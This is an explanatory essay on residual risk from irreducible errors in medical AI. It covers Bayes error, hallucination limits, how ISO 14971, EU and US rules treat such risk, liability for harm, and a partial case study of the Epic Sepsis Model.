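# Residual risk in medical AI when errors are intrinsic to the model

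## What makes an error intrinsic, and what risk is left

Clinical prediction systems are computer programs that use a patient's recorded data to estimate things such as whether a scan shows cancer, how likely an infection is to become dangerous, or which drug would suit the patient. Most current ones use machine learning, in which engineers fit the program (the model) to the records of earlier patients instead of writing its rules by hand. All of these systems make errors, and developers put most of their effort into those that more records or more careful training will remove. Some errors are *intrinsic*, meaning that better training of the same kind of model on the same kind of data would not remove them.

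In December 2025 Carlos Gershenson, who studies complex systems at Binghamton University, responded to a bill in the US House of Representatives that would let AI systems prescribe drugs on their own. His article first appeared in The Conversation, and Naked Capitalism reposted it as *AI's Errors May Be Impossible to Eliminate*. He argued that the categories in medical data overlap, because different diseases can produce the same symptoms and one disease can produce different symptoms, so no AI system will sort them without error. Mistakes may therefore be "baked into the technology", and this could mean that where health is at stake "human supervision will always be necessary". The overlap does imply lasting error, but Gershenson needs a further premise, which he does not supply, to conclude that supervision must be permanent.

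Supervision is one of several things a hospital can do about a system that will keep making errors. *Human review* means that a clinician checks the output before it takes effect. A *fallback rule* sets out in advance, as a fixed rule, when the system must not decide and what happens instead. The usual form is *deferral*, which passes uncertain cases to a human. *Restricted use* allows the system only for stated patients, tasks or settings. The hospital can also choose not to use the system, in which case patients get *usual care*, which includes human errors. Review, fallback rules and restrictions are all *risk controls*, measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. *Residual risk* is the risk of harm that remains after the manufacturer and the hospital have applied all their risk controls. Device law has its own tests for how much residual risk is acceptable.

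Some controls lower the residual risk, while others only change who is responsible for it. Gershenson is concerned about both. He writes that an AI misdiagnosis falls into "a legal limbo", where it is unclear whether the developer, the insurer or the pharmacy is responsible. Requiring a doctor's signature would partly settle that even if the doctor never changed a prescription, so lower risk and clearer responsibility need separate evidence.

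### An error that no rule can avoid

Suppose a blood test gives a result x between 0 and 1, every value is equally common, and a patient's chance of having the disease equals x. Among patients with a result of 0.8, eight in ten are ill. The best rule flags them all and is wrong about two in ten, because nothing in the result separates those two from the other eight. At 0.5, the rule does no better than a coin toss. In general, the best rule flags everyone above 0.5, and its chance of error at any result is the smaller of x and 1 − x. That chance rises from 0 to one half as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x reaches 1, so its average over all patients is one quarter.

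This 25% is the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate that any method can reach with a given set of inputs. The argument doesn't depend on how the rule works, so it applies to doctors as well as neural networks.

In a group of 1,000 such patients, 500 are ill. The rule misses 125 of them and raises 125 false alarms. Its *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients it flags, is 75%, and so is its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it does not flag.

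The Bayes error sets the minimum number of errors, but not how much harm they do. If a missed case does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the hospital can lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. Misses then fall from 125 to 20 and false alarms rise from 125 to 320, giving a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 36%. Total errors rise from 250 to 340, but if each miss counts as four false alarms, the harm falls from 625 units to 400. A hospital can therefore cut the harm from intrinsic error substantially without improving the model, provided it knows how much harm each kind of error does.

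The 25% is also a limit of the blood test, not of the disease. If a second test gives the right answer for 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to x, the best rule is to follow the second test when x is between 0.1 and 0.9 and to follow x otherwise. This reduces the lowest possible error from 25% to 9%. Gershenson gives a similar example. A model given only the age, weight and height of dogs will confuse some malamutes with some Dobermans, however many dogs the data set contains. Photographs would prevent most of these mistakes.

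### Estimating the limit from records

The example states the probabilities, but a hospital has only its records from which to estimate how much error is unavoidable. *The Art of Misclassification* (Franco, Febres and colleagues, 2025), from Gershenson's laboratory, proposes a method for this. It defines a "classificability limit", an upper bound on the accuracy that any classifier can reach on a given problem, using entropy, a measure of how mixed the categories are at each point in the data. The limit is 100% when the categories never mix and falls to 50%, the same as guessing, when two equally common categories mix completely.

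To estimate the limit, the method finds the patients in the records who are most similar to each patient and counts how many fall into each category. If 12 of the 16 most similar patients have the disease, the best guess is "ill", which will be wrong about a quarter of the time. Franco and colleagues scale their entropy to equal exactly this error rate, which is one minus the share of the most common category. They average the values over all patients and subtract the result from one, which gives an estimate of one minus the Bayes error. For the blood test, the estimate should be 75%.

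The paper uses the same two distributions, x and 1 − x, to compare large and small models. A six-layer neural network did worse than a three-layer one, and an unconstrained random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) did worse than a constrained one, even on large samples. Extra size could not take a model past the limit, and in these tests the larger models fell further short of it.

The estimate's weakness is that it depends on how "similar" is defined. If the neighbourhood is very small, almost every patient is alone in it, no group looks mixed, and the estimated limit goes to 100%. If the neighbourhood covers the whole data set, the estimate becomes the share of the most common category, so on a ward where 95% of patients do not have the disease, the limit would be 95% whatever the inputs were. A sensible size lies somewhere between, and finding it takes a great many patients.

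The number of patients needed depends on the number of inputs. Franco and colleagues suggest at least 20 data points for every possible combination of input values. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations, which would require about 20,000 patients, and twenty such inputs would require about 21 million. This is a rule of thumb, and they note that real data cluster, which reduces the requirement somewhat. Simulations also show that more inputs require more data. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) tested several estimators on artificial data whose true Bayes error could be calculated. The nearest-neighbour kind was the most accurate, but keeping its 95% range under five percentage points took at least 1,000 samples per category, and 2,500 once there were four inputs, while a hospital record can have hundreds of inputs.

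The estimate can be wrong on real data. Franco and colleagues trained four standard models on public data sets from health care, ecology and other fields. Their estimate of the highest possible accuracy was mostly close to the best model's accuracy, but on several data sets the models exceeded it. One data set grades cars by a fixed rule based on six attributes, so the true limit is 100%, yet the estimate was well below what the models achieved. Franco and colleagues attribute these errors to small samples and a poor measure of distance between cases. When a developer reports that a product has "reached the limit of the data", the estimated limit may therefore be too low, and the product may still have room to improve.

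An indirect sign is easier to get. If classifiers that work on different principles all stop at the same accuracy, the data are a more likely cause than the classifiers. *Classification at the Accuracy Limit* (Metzner, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) showed this on artificial data with a known ceiling of about 69%, which all three of its classifiers reached. On brain recordings from 68 sleepers, two of the three reached nearly the same accuracy, which the paper took as an indication of the ceiling for telling sleep stages apart. This evidence is only suggestive, because models fitted to the same records can also share the same mistake.

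Gershenson has more direct evidence from outside medicine. His group used records of more than half a million people to predict which students at Mexico's national university would finish their degrees on time. The best algorithms reached about 80% accuracy. Many students had identical records, but some of them finished on time and others did not. No algorithm can separate identical records, so this overlap can be seen directly in the data, without an estimator. For prescribing, the task that prompted his article, he gives no such figure and argues from examples such as fever, which can come from a respiratory or digestive illness. Such figures are scarce across medicine, and Rosenthal and Sabuncu (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine*, note a lack of both tools and experimental studies for measuring these limits.

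### Four sources of lasting error

How far overlap between patients can be reduced depends on whether the task is diagnosis or prognosis. In diagnosis the disease is already present, so a better test can in principle find it, but in prognosis part of the outcome has not happened yet. Gershenson's students lost jobs, lost relatives or became pregnant after the university had collected its data, and no first-year questionnaire would have predicted these events. Rosenthal and Sabuncu similarly argue that in medicine errors compound as a forecast reaches further ahead. They say more data and bigger models help a system reach the ceiling on accuracy, while new kinds of measurement, such as genetic profiles of tumours or data from wearable sensors, can raise that ceiling.

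A model can also err by accurately predicting the wrong thing. Fortune (2023) describes an algorithm that picked out patients for extra care, using past spending on health care as a stand-in for health. Black patients had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so less was spent on them and the algorithm rated them healthier than they were. After a correction, the share of Black patients whom it identified for extra care rose from 18% to 47%. Overlap contributed little to this error. With richer inputs, the same algorithm would have predicted spending more accurately and still passed over the same people. Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal this kind of fault, because they score the model against the target its developers chose.

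Past treatment distorts records in a subtler way. Suppose 20% of one group of patients would die without treatment. Doctors know this, treat all of them, and bring deaths down to 5%. In a second group, 10% die, and nobody treats them. A model that learns from these records will rank the first group as safer. That ranking is a correct forecast of what happens under current practice, but using it to decide to send the first group home could kill people. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, mention a related problem called "selective labels", in which some outcomes are missing from the records because of earlier decisions. For example, a patient who was never sent for a biopsy has no biopsy result. Once a model is in use, its output also shapes later records, and some predictions then help to bring about the outcome they predict.

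Language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the first stage of training, in which developers fit a "base model" to the statistics of a huge body of text. Any language model can also be used to sort statements into valid and invalid, by checking whether it gives a statement more than a certain probability. The paper proves that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice this sorter's error rate. The approximation is close when there are far more wrong answers than right ones and the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies on average.

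The sorter is bound to fail on facts that follow no pattern. For example, knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help it with a birthday that the training text never mentions. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text has no errors. Medical text presumably has such facts too, such as a side effect described in a single case report.

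This resembles Gershenson's argument, but Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, hold that hallucinations are inevitable only in base models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, and later training can move a language model closer to that behavior. Developers have had little reason to push hard for this, because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only gain points. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

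Declining to answer can also withhold correct answers, though. In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and withhold the answer whenever the two attempts disagreed. This reduced both wrong and right answers. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer. Abstaining replaces a false statement with an unanswered question, which somebody in a clinic still has to deal with. Abstention is therefore a form of deferral, and its value depends on who receives the question. There is little evidence from clinics. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review,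 found 21 relevant sources, only five of which were empirical studies or tests of models.

The remedies differ from source to source:

| Source of error | New test or other input | New target | New model, same data and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping patients | Yes, if the missing fact already exists | No | No |
| Wrongly chosen target | No | Yes | No |
| Records shaped by past treatment | Partly, if it captures who got treatment and why | Partly: risk without treatment, if some records show it | No |
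| False statements by a language model | Partly: search or a drug database | Yes: training and scoring that penalise wrong answers more than abstention | Partly: a better model still has to guess at one-off facts |

A more powerful model does not reduce errors from the first three sources, and this is the strongest part of Gershenson's case. The table also shows that much can still be done about errors described as "impossible to eliminate". Someone who chose the wrong target can choose another, and a hospital can often order another test.

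### Does a lasting error call for a human?

In the blood test example, a doctor who checks the software's output but sees only x can only apply another rule based on x, and the best such rule is wrong 25% of the time. She therefore cannot improve on the software, and if she reverses one decision in ten without regard to the result, the error rate rises from 25% to 30%. If she also examines the patient, and the examination is as good as the second test described earlier (right in 90% of cases and independent of x), the error rate can fall to 9%. This improvement comes entirely from information the software did not have, not from her being human.

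Overlap in the data therefore supports human review only together with a claim about what the reviewer knows. Alur and colleagues give hospitals a way to test that claim. They first sort patients into groups within which no model of a chosen kind can tell who is ill. Within each group, they then measure the covariance between the clinician's judgement and the outcome, which is zero when the two have no linear relation. If the covariance is zero, a prediction that combines the model and the clinician gives the clinician no weight. Otherwise, the combined prediction beats every model of that kind, and the average squared error falls by at least four times the square of the covariance, up to a small approximation term. For the patients whose blood result is close to 0.5, for example, the software can only predict 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25. The doctor's examination has a covariance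 of 0.2 with the disease, so the error falls by 0.16, to 0.09.

In a test on chest X-rays, human readers did not outperform the algorithms on average, but the method identified a subset of nearly 30% of patients for whom human judgement could improve the prediction. It did so without knowing how each case would turn out. The human readings also added a good deal in cases where several models agreed, so agreement among models should not be taken as proof that predictions cannot be improved. An earlier paper, *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), uses a constructed example to show that an expert can be much less accurate than an algorithm overall and still have information that no algorithm could extract from the data. Comparing the average accuracy of doctor and machine, which is what most people ask for, therefore does not settle whether the doctor should stay involved.

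The X-ray result gives Gershenson limited support. It shows a benefit for about three patients in ten, which supports sending those patients to a human but only weakly supports having a human check everybody. The prediction in that task also could not change whether the patient had the disease, and prescribing is different in that respect. The gain comes from a formula that learns from past cases how much weight to give the clinician's opinion in each group. Hospitals seldom use such a formula. Usually a clinician sees the output and then decides, and clinicians in that position tend to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong (*automation bias*). Gershenson writes that combinations of humans and machines "tend to be better than each on their own", but the theorem supports this only for one particular way of combining them.

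The editor who reposted the article on Naked Capitalism dislikes medical AI, but she also thought that having doctors review its recommendations was likely to prove "the worst of all possible worlds". She cited a report in The Lancet that doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies became worse at spotting dangerous polyps without it. If this happens generally, doctors who review AI recommendations will gradually lose the knowledge that makes their review useful.

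Errors that a reviewer can catch are a better reason for supervision than intrinsic error. A reviewer can notice a wrong weight in the record, or look up a drug interaction that a language model invented. Such faults justify keeping a human involved while they are common, but less so as they become rarer, so they do not show that supervision is "always" needed. A reviewer is less likely to catch a wrong target, because the gap between 18% and 47% is visible in totals but hardly at all in any single patient.

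Gershenson also appeals to the precautionary principle and says it is too early for AI to prescribe without oversight. This claim is more modest than the one about permanent supervision and easier to defend, but it still needs a comparison with usual care. Gershenson grants that humans make errors too, and if lasting error were enough to require a supervisor, every supervising doctor would need one as well. Whether it is too early for AI to prescribe unsupervised depends on how often the software would harm patients and how often the doctors who prescribe now do so, and he gives no figure for either.

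## What the rules require when a risk cannot be reduced further

No regulator requires a medical device to be free of error. Manufacturers of pacemakers, infusion pumps and diagnostic software generally follow the same international standard, ISO 14971, which sets out how to decide whether the risk left in a product is acceptable. An intrinsic error therefore doesn't by itself keep a product off the market, but the manufacturer must document what it did about the error and, in some cases, show that the benefit outweighs the harm.

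### The steps of ISO 14971

The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The manufacturer first writes a plan that states which combinations it will accept. It then lists the ways the device could hurt someone and estimates the probability and severity of each harm.

The blood-test software described earlier misses 125 ill patients in every 1,000 people tested, but not every miss causes harm. The doctor may find the disease another way, or the disease may progress so slowly that the delay makes no difference. If one missed patient in five ends up seriously worse off, the estimate is 25 serious harms per 1,000 tests. Whether a miss leads to harm depends on what happens around the software, and many controls act at that stage. If the manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of harm, it must list and evaluate the possible consequences.

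When a risk exceeds what the plan allows, the manufacturer applies controls in a fixed order of priority. The first is safer design, which for the blood test could mean adding a second test as an input or changing the threshold. The second is protective measures, which could include a built-in fallback rule that withholds the software's answer when the result lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and sends the patient to a doctor. The last is information for users, which includes warnings, instructions and, where appropriate, training. A manufacturer may combine these controls, but it may not substitute a warning for a practicable design change.

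The place of human review in this order depends on how it is set up. If the program hides its estimate until the doctor has entered her own, the check is part of the device and would count as a protective measure. If the check is only an instruction in the manual, it is information for users. Either way, the manufacturer must verify that the control is in place and that it works. It must also look for new risks that the control creates, such as doctors starting to ignore a program that defers too often.

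The manufacturer then compares the residual risk with the limits in its plan. It may turn to benefit-risk analysis only if the residual risk is "not judged acceptable" and "further risk control is not practicable", conditions quoted in *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a proposed method for managing the quality of high-risk AI. The manufacturer therefore cannot use its product's benefits to justify a risk that it still has a practicable way to reduce. Benefits here include positive effects on patient management or public health. The manufacturer of a screening program that shortened waiting lists could arguably weigh that gain against the cancers the program missed, even though the gain and the harm would fall on different people.

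If the evidence does not show that the benefits outweigh the risk, the manufacturer can change the device or its intended use. Otherwise the risk remains unacceptable, and the manufacturer cannot claim to have met the standard. When the error is intrinsic to the model, narrowing the intended use is often the most realistic choice. For example, the manufacturer could sell the blood-test software only for results below 0.1 or above 0.9. The software would then classify one patient in five with a 5% error rate, instead of classifying everyone with a 25% error rate. The other four in five would get usual care, with whatever errors that involves.

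After evaluating each risk individually, the manufacturer judges the overall residual risk, because many small risks can add up to a large one. It must tell users about the significant risks that remain and keep collecting data once the product is on sale. If a risk turns out to be larger than estimated, the manufacturer must reassess it.

The weak point of this procedure is that the manufacturer sets its own limits. The limits must reflect the state of the art, but ISO 14971 contains no maximum error rate. Two companies selling the same model could set different limits, so that only one would need a benefit-risk analysis.

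### What European law adds

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is stricter, because its Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, even when a risk already falls within the limits in their plan. Elia and colleagues therefore caution that the concept of acceptable risk needs careful handling. They also quote the regulation's qualification that the reduction must come "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio".

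That qualification matters for intrinsic errors because reducing one kind of mistake usually increases another. In the blood test example, the duty to reduce risk arguably requires the lower threshold of 0.2, which cut the harm to 400 units. Lowering the threshold to zero, so that the software flags everyone, would prevent the last 20 misses but add 180 false alarms. The harm would rise again to 500 units, so the regulation does not require it. A manufacturer that calls an error irreducible has therefore not met the duty until it has also examined the threshold, the inputs and the intended use.

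The EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024, adds a second set of duties for "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, which covers most software for diagnosis or treatment decisions. Article 9 requires developers to bring the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to an acceptable level. It puts risk controls in much the same order as ISO 14971, and developers may combine the risk management it requires with what device law already requires.

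Article 9 covers only risks that developers can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. The developer of a clinical system would have a weak argument that an error training cannot remove falls outside the article, because design also includes the choice of threshold, target and fallback rule. Each of these can change the harm even if the model does not improve.

Human oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks, in particular those that persist after the developer has met the Act's other requirements. Gershenson gives human supervision a similar role. The developer must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, although a doctor can know about the bias and still have it. Article 14 does not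 specify what share of errors overseers must catch. It requires confirmation by two people only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, and not for any medical use.

Hospitals have duties of their own under Article 26. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for health care facilities (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), explains that a hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. Assigning oversight to a junior doctor who may not overrule the system would not satisfy this. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In an EU study cited in the guide, only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act.

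The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply to AI in such products from 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. The new date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. The guide by Dennstädt and colleagues, published a month before the amendment, gives August 2026, the Act's general date for high-risk systems.

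A manufacturer that has lawfully put at least one unit of a product model on the market before the deadline may go on selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays materially unchanged. This is awkward for intrinsic errors, because replacing a badly chosen target after August 2028 could trigger the full set of duties, while leaving the fault in place would not. The Medical Device Regulation would still apply in both cases.

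The amendment also weakened a duty that had, since February 2025, required developers and hospitals to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Cooley explains that the Commission and member states must now "support and facilitate" such training instead. Dennstädt and colleagues had argued that clinicians cannot oversee or overrule a system without this understanding. The Article 26 requirement for competent overseers remains, but it takes effect later, with the other high-risk duties.

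Medical devices did not get their own exemption. They remain subject to both the AI Act and the device rules, according to the *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association. However, the European Union regulation lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. A separate bill, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), could go further. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, written before the Omnibus became law, says the bill would make the device rules the primary framework. For now, patients in Europe depend on the Medical Device Regulation, and Article 14 protects them only if developers follow it early.

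### The American exemption for software that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software only if it counts as a medical device, and a 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, takes some decision-support software out of that category. In January 2026 the FDA issued a revised guidance document, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, on how it interprets the exemption. The software must meet four conditions:

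- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by describing in plain language which patients the software is for, what inputs it uses, how its algorithm works and how well it did in validation. Software for urgent decisions generally does not meet this condition, because the doctor has no time to do a review. The 2026 version is more lenient than the 2022 one about software that offers a single recommendation. Under it, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option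 is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold.

The FDA does not examine the error rate of exempt software or require a benefit-risk analysis. The exemption instead requires that the doctor be able to review the software's recommendation, but developers do not have to prove that this review reduces errors.

Explaining the software to a doctor often won't help with overlapping patients, because a doctor who sees only the software's inputs cannot improve on its rule, however well she understands it. For these patients, the explanation is useful mainly because it tells her when to look for more information. It is more useful against other faults. She can check an outdated diagnosis in the record against the patient in front of her, and if she reads that a score of "health need" predicts spending, she has good reason to distrust it.

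Software that still counts as a device must meet the FDA's requirements, and the agency recognises ISO 14971 for risk management. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that the FDA was considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach to devices that use generative AI. It also opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Monitoring after sale is particularly valuable for intrinsic errors, because estimates of the lowest possible error rate are so unreliable before a product is in use.

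### Who answers for the harm that remains

Even when a manufacturer meets all of these rules, its product will still harm some patients. In most US states, the health care provider is liable when an AI tool goes wrong, according to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes him describing a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will control and be responsible for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Hospitals worry that agents might act outside protected systems and expose patients' private data, and that clinicians may not know why an agent made a decision.

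Malpractice law usually requires negligence, but if the software worked as described and the doctor used it sensibly, an intrinsic error may harm a patient without anyone being at fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, leaves a similar gap. It makes software manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence, but the patient must still show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A system that errs as often as its documentation states may not meet that definition.

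The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, published a framework for such cases on 29 October 2026. It divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also criticises indemnification clauses, the terms in vendors' contracts that settle in advance who pays for legal losses. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). According to Tanner, the AMA's principle is that whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or limit the harm should be accountable.

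This principle suits lasting errors better than a rule that makes one party liable for everything. Only the developer can replace a wrong target. The hospital decides which patients the system is used for and how much time staff have to check its output, and the doctor can examine the patient. Holding a party liable for an outcome it could not have changed may compensate patients, but it does not prevent harm. For errors that nobody could have prevented, a no-fault fund, like the one the United States runs for vaccine injuries, might pay them with fewer disputes.

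In November the AMA went further, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Bettelheim reported that it also wants developers to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Where a hospital or insurer requires the use of a product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors. Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice* describes an earlier policy that already said whoever mandates the use of AI should bear all the liability, and that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis.

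The best argument for shielding doctors from liability is that they often cannot see the system's mistake. A system may recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot verify, or it may misjudge how urgent a case is before the doctor knows about it. The argument against a shield is that doctors who are not liable have less reason to check for the mistakes they could find. Doctors disagree on this. A speaker on an AMA panel, quoted in Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, said that physicians who use AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes".

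Software that is exempt from FDA regulation is, by definition, intended for doctors who independently review its recommendations. A doctor who accepted a recommendation without reviewing it would not have used the software as intended, so a liability shield that covers use "as intended" might not protect her. Under the AMA's own June 2026 policy, decision-support tools should give physicians information they can understand and evaluate (Physicians Practice, 2026). As the tools get better at this, doctors will find it harder to argue that they could not judge the advice.

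Developers can also use the doctor's role to protect themselves. In a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer avoided liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause can protect the developer whether or not a doctor could have spotted the error. But Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Hospitals would welcome that, since they generally want developers to monitor the systems' performance. Some companies are starting to accept part of the risk. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals under Utah's waiver of licensing rules, has bought malpractice insurance.

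### Whether a warning or a signature lowers risk

A licence that leaves the decision to the doctor looks much like a safety instruction, and it can be hard to tell whether such wording protects the patient or the company. One argument for counting it as a risk control is that ISO 14971, the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act all include information for users among the controls, and Article 14 of the AI Act gives human overseers the job of dealing with the risks that persist. Instructions also change behaviour. If a manual states that a system is unsuitable for children and staff comply, the system will not harm any children. The prospect of blame can change behaviour too, since a doctor who will have to answer for a result may examine it more carefully.

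A warning to users does not change the model. Under an annex to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, manufacturers were not to count the information they gave users as reducing risk. The device law of the time required them to inform users of residual risks, and the rationale in the annex was that informing people about a risk does not make it smaller.

Later guidance on the standard separates instructions from disclosure, which resolves part of the disagreement. "This software is wrong about one patient in four" only discloses a risk, while "Order a second test if the result is between 0.1 and 0.9" is an instruction. If every doctor followed it, using the accurate second test described earlier, the error rate would fall from 25% to 9%. If doctors followed it in a random half of cases, the error rate would be 17%. The manufacturer can measure compliance, so it can also measure how much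 the instruction reduces errors.

A duty to sign off is harder to defend. The person signing needs information that the software lacks, time to use it, and the freedom to disagree with the software. Hospitals can arrange all three, but a duty to sign off does not guarantee any of them.

ISO 14971 already requires manufacturers to verify that each risk control is effective, and sign-off should have to pass that test. A company that claims sign-off catches half of its software's errors should have evidence that clinicians catch that many under ordinary working conditions. Without that evidence, it should judge the residual risk as if nobody were checking. This would sometimes be unfair to a product that careful clinicians do check, and some useful products would fail their benefit-risk analysis. The opposite mistake is worse, because it puts a product on the market based on a check that may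 not happen.

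## A sepsis alarm that leaves the checking to staff

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. It plays a part in about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs resemble those of many other illnesses, so hospitals use software to watch for them. Epic Systems builds the best-known program, the Epic Sepsis Model, into its electronic records, which more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. The program only raises an alarm, and a nurse or doctor decides whether it is right. Hundreds of hospitals have used the model this way since 2018, so it is a good test of human review as a risk control.

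About every 15 minutes, the software uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. The current version uses age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, drugs and procedures. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and a score at or above it sets off the alarm. Aquino, in the magazine CAP Today, described a hospital where a score of 6 in the emergency department, or 8 on a ward, opens a pop-up window. Clinicians can open a prepared set of sepsis orders. They can also answer that the symptoms do not fit, that the patient needs further assessment, or that treatment is already under way.

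### The Michigan validation

Epic fitted the first version to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above a randomly chosen patient who does not, so random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

The first prominent outside check came from the University of Michigan's hospitals, which used the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. A later meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies with more than 900,000 encounters and found an AUC of 0.65, so Michigan's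 result was not unusual.

With the threshold at 6, the alarm went off in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Of those patients, 843 had sepsis, and the software missed the other 1,709 cases (67%). Staff who examined each flagged patient once would have seen about eight patients for every true case. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the same figure, but Healthcare Innovation reported 15 for the same policy, which does not fit the study's counts. Examining patients at random would have found one case in 15, so the alarm did not quite double the yield. Staff who examined patients every time a score reached the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, would have made 109 examinations per case.

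Staff also learned nothing new from most of the true alarms. Of the 843 septic patients whom the software flagged, 660 received timely antibiotics anyway. The alarm might have helped the other 183, or one patient for every 38 hospital stays in which it went off.

Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said Michigan's low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. In *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), Epic argued that predictive models need local tuning, that it gives every customer a tool to measure the model's accuracy on its own patients, and that the routines around an alarm matter as much as the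 mathematics.

The points about the 183 patients and about routines are fair, but the complaint about the threshold is weaker. A score of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, and a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at 6. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. In its reply, Epic also makes hospitals responsible for finding out how well the product works, and many never check.

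### What the first version had learned

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed much of the gap between the two AUCs to what the model was trained to predict. Epic had counted a patient as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. "However, we know that clinicians miss sepsis," Singh said. More records would not have corrected this error, or the one in the algorithm that predicted spending instead of health.

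The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could thereby raise the patient's score, and the software would then alert her to her own suspicion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such hints. They took 77,582 Michigan hospital stays and scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the later data:

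| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
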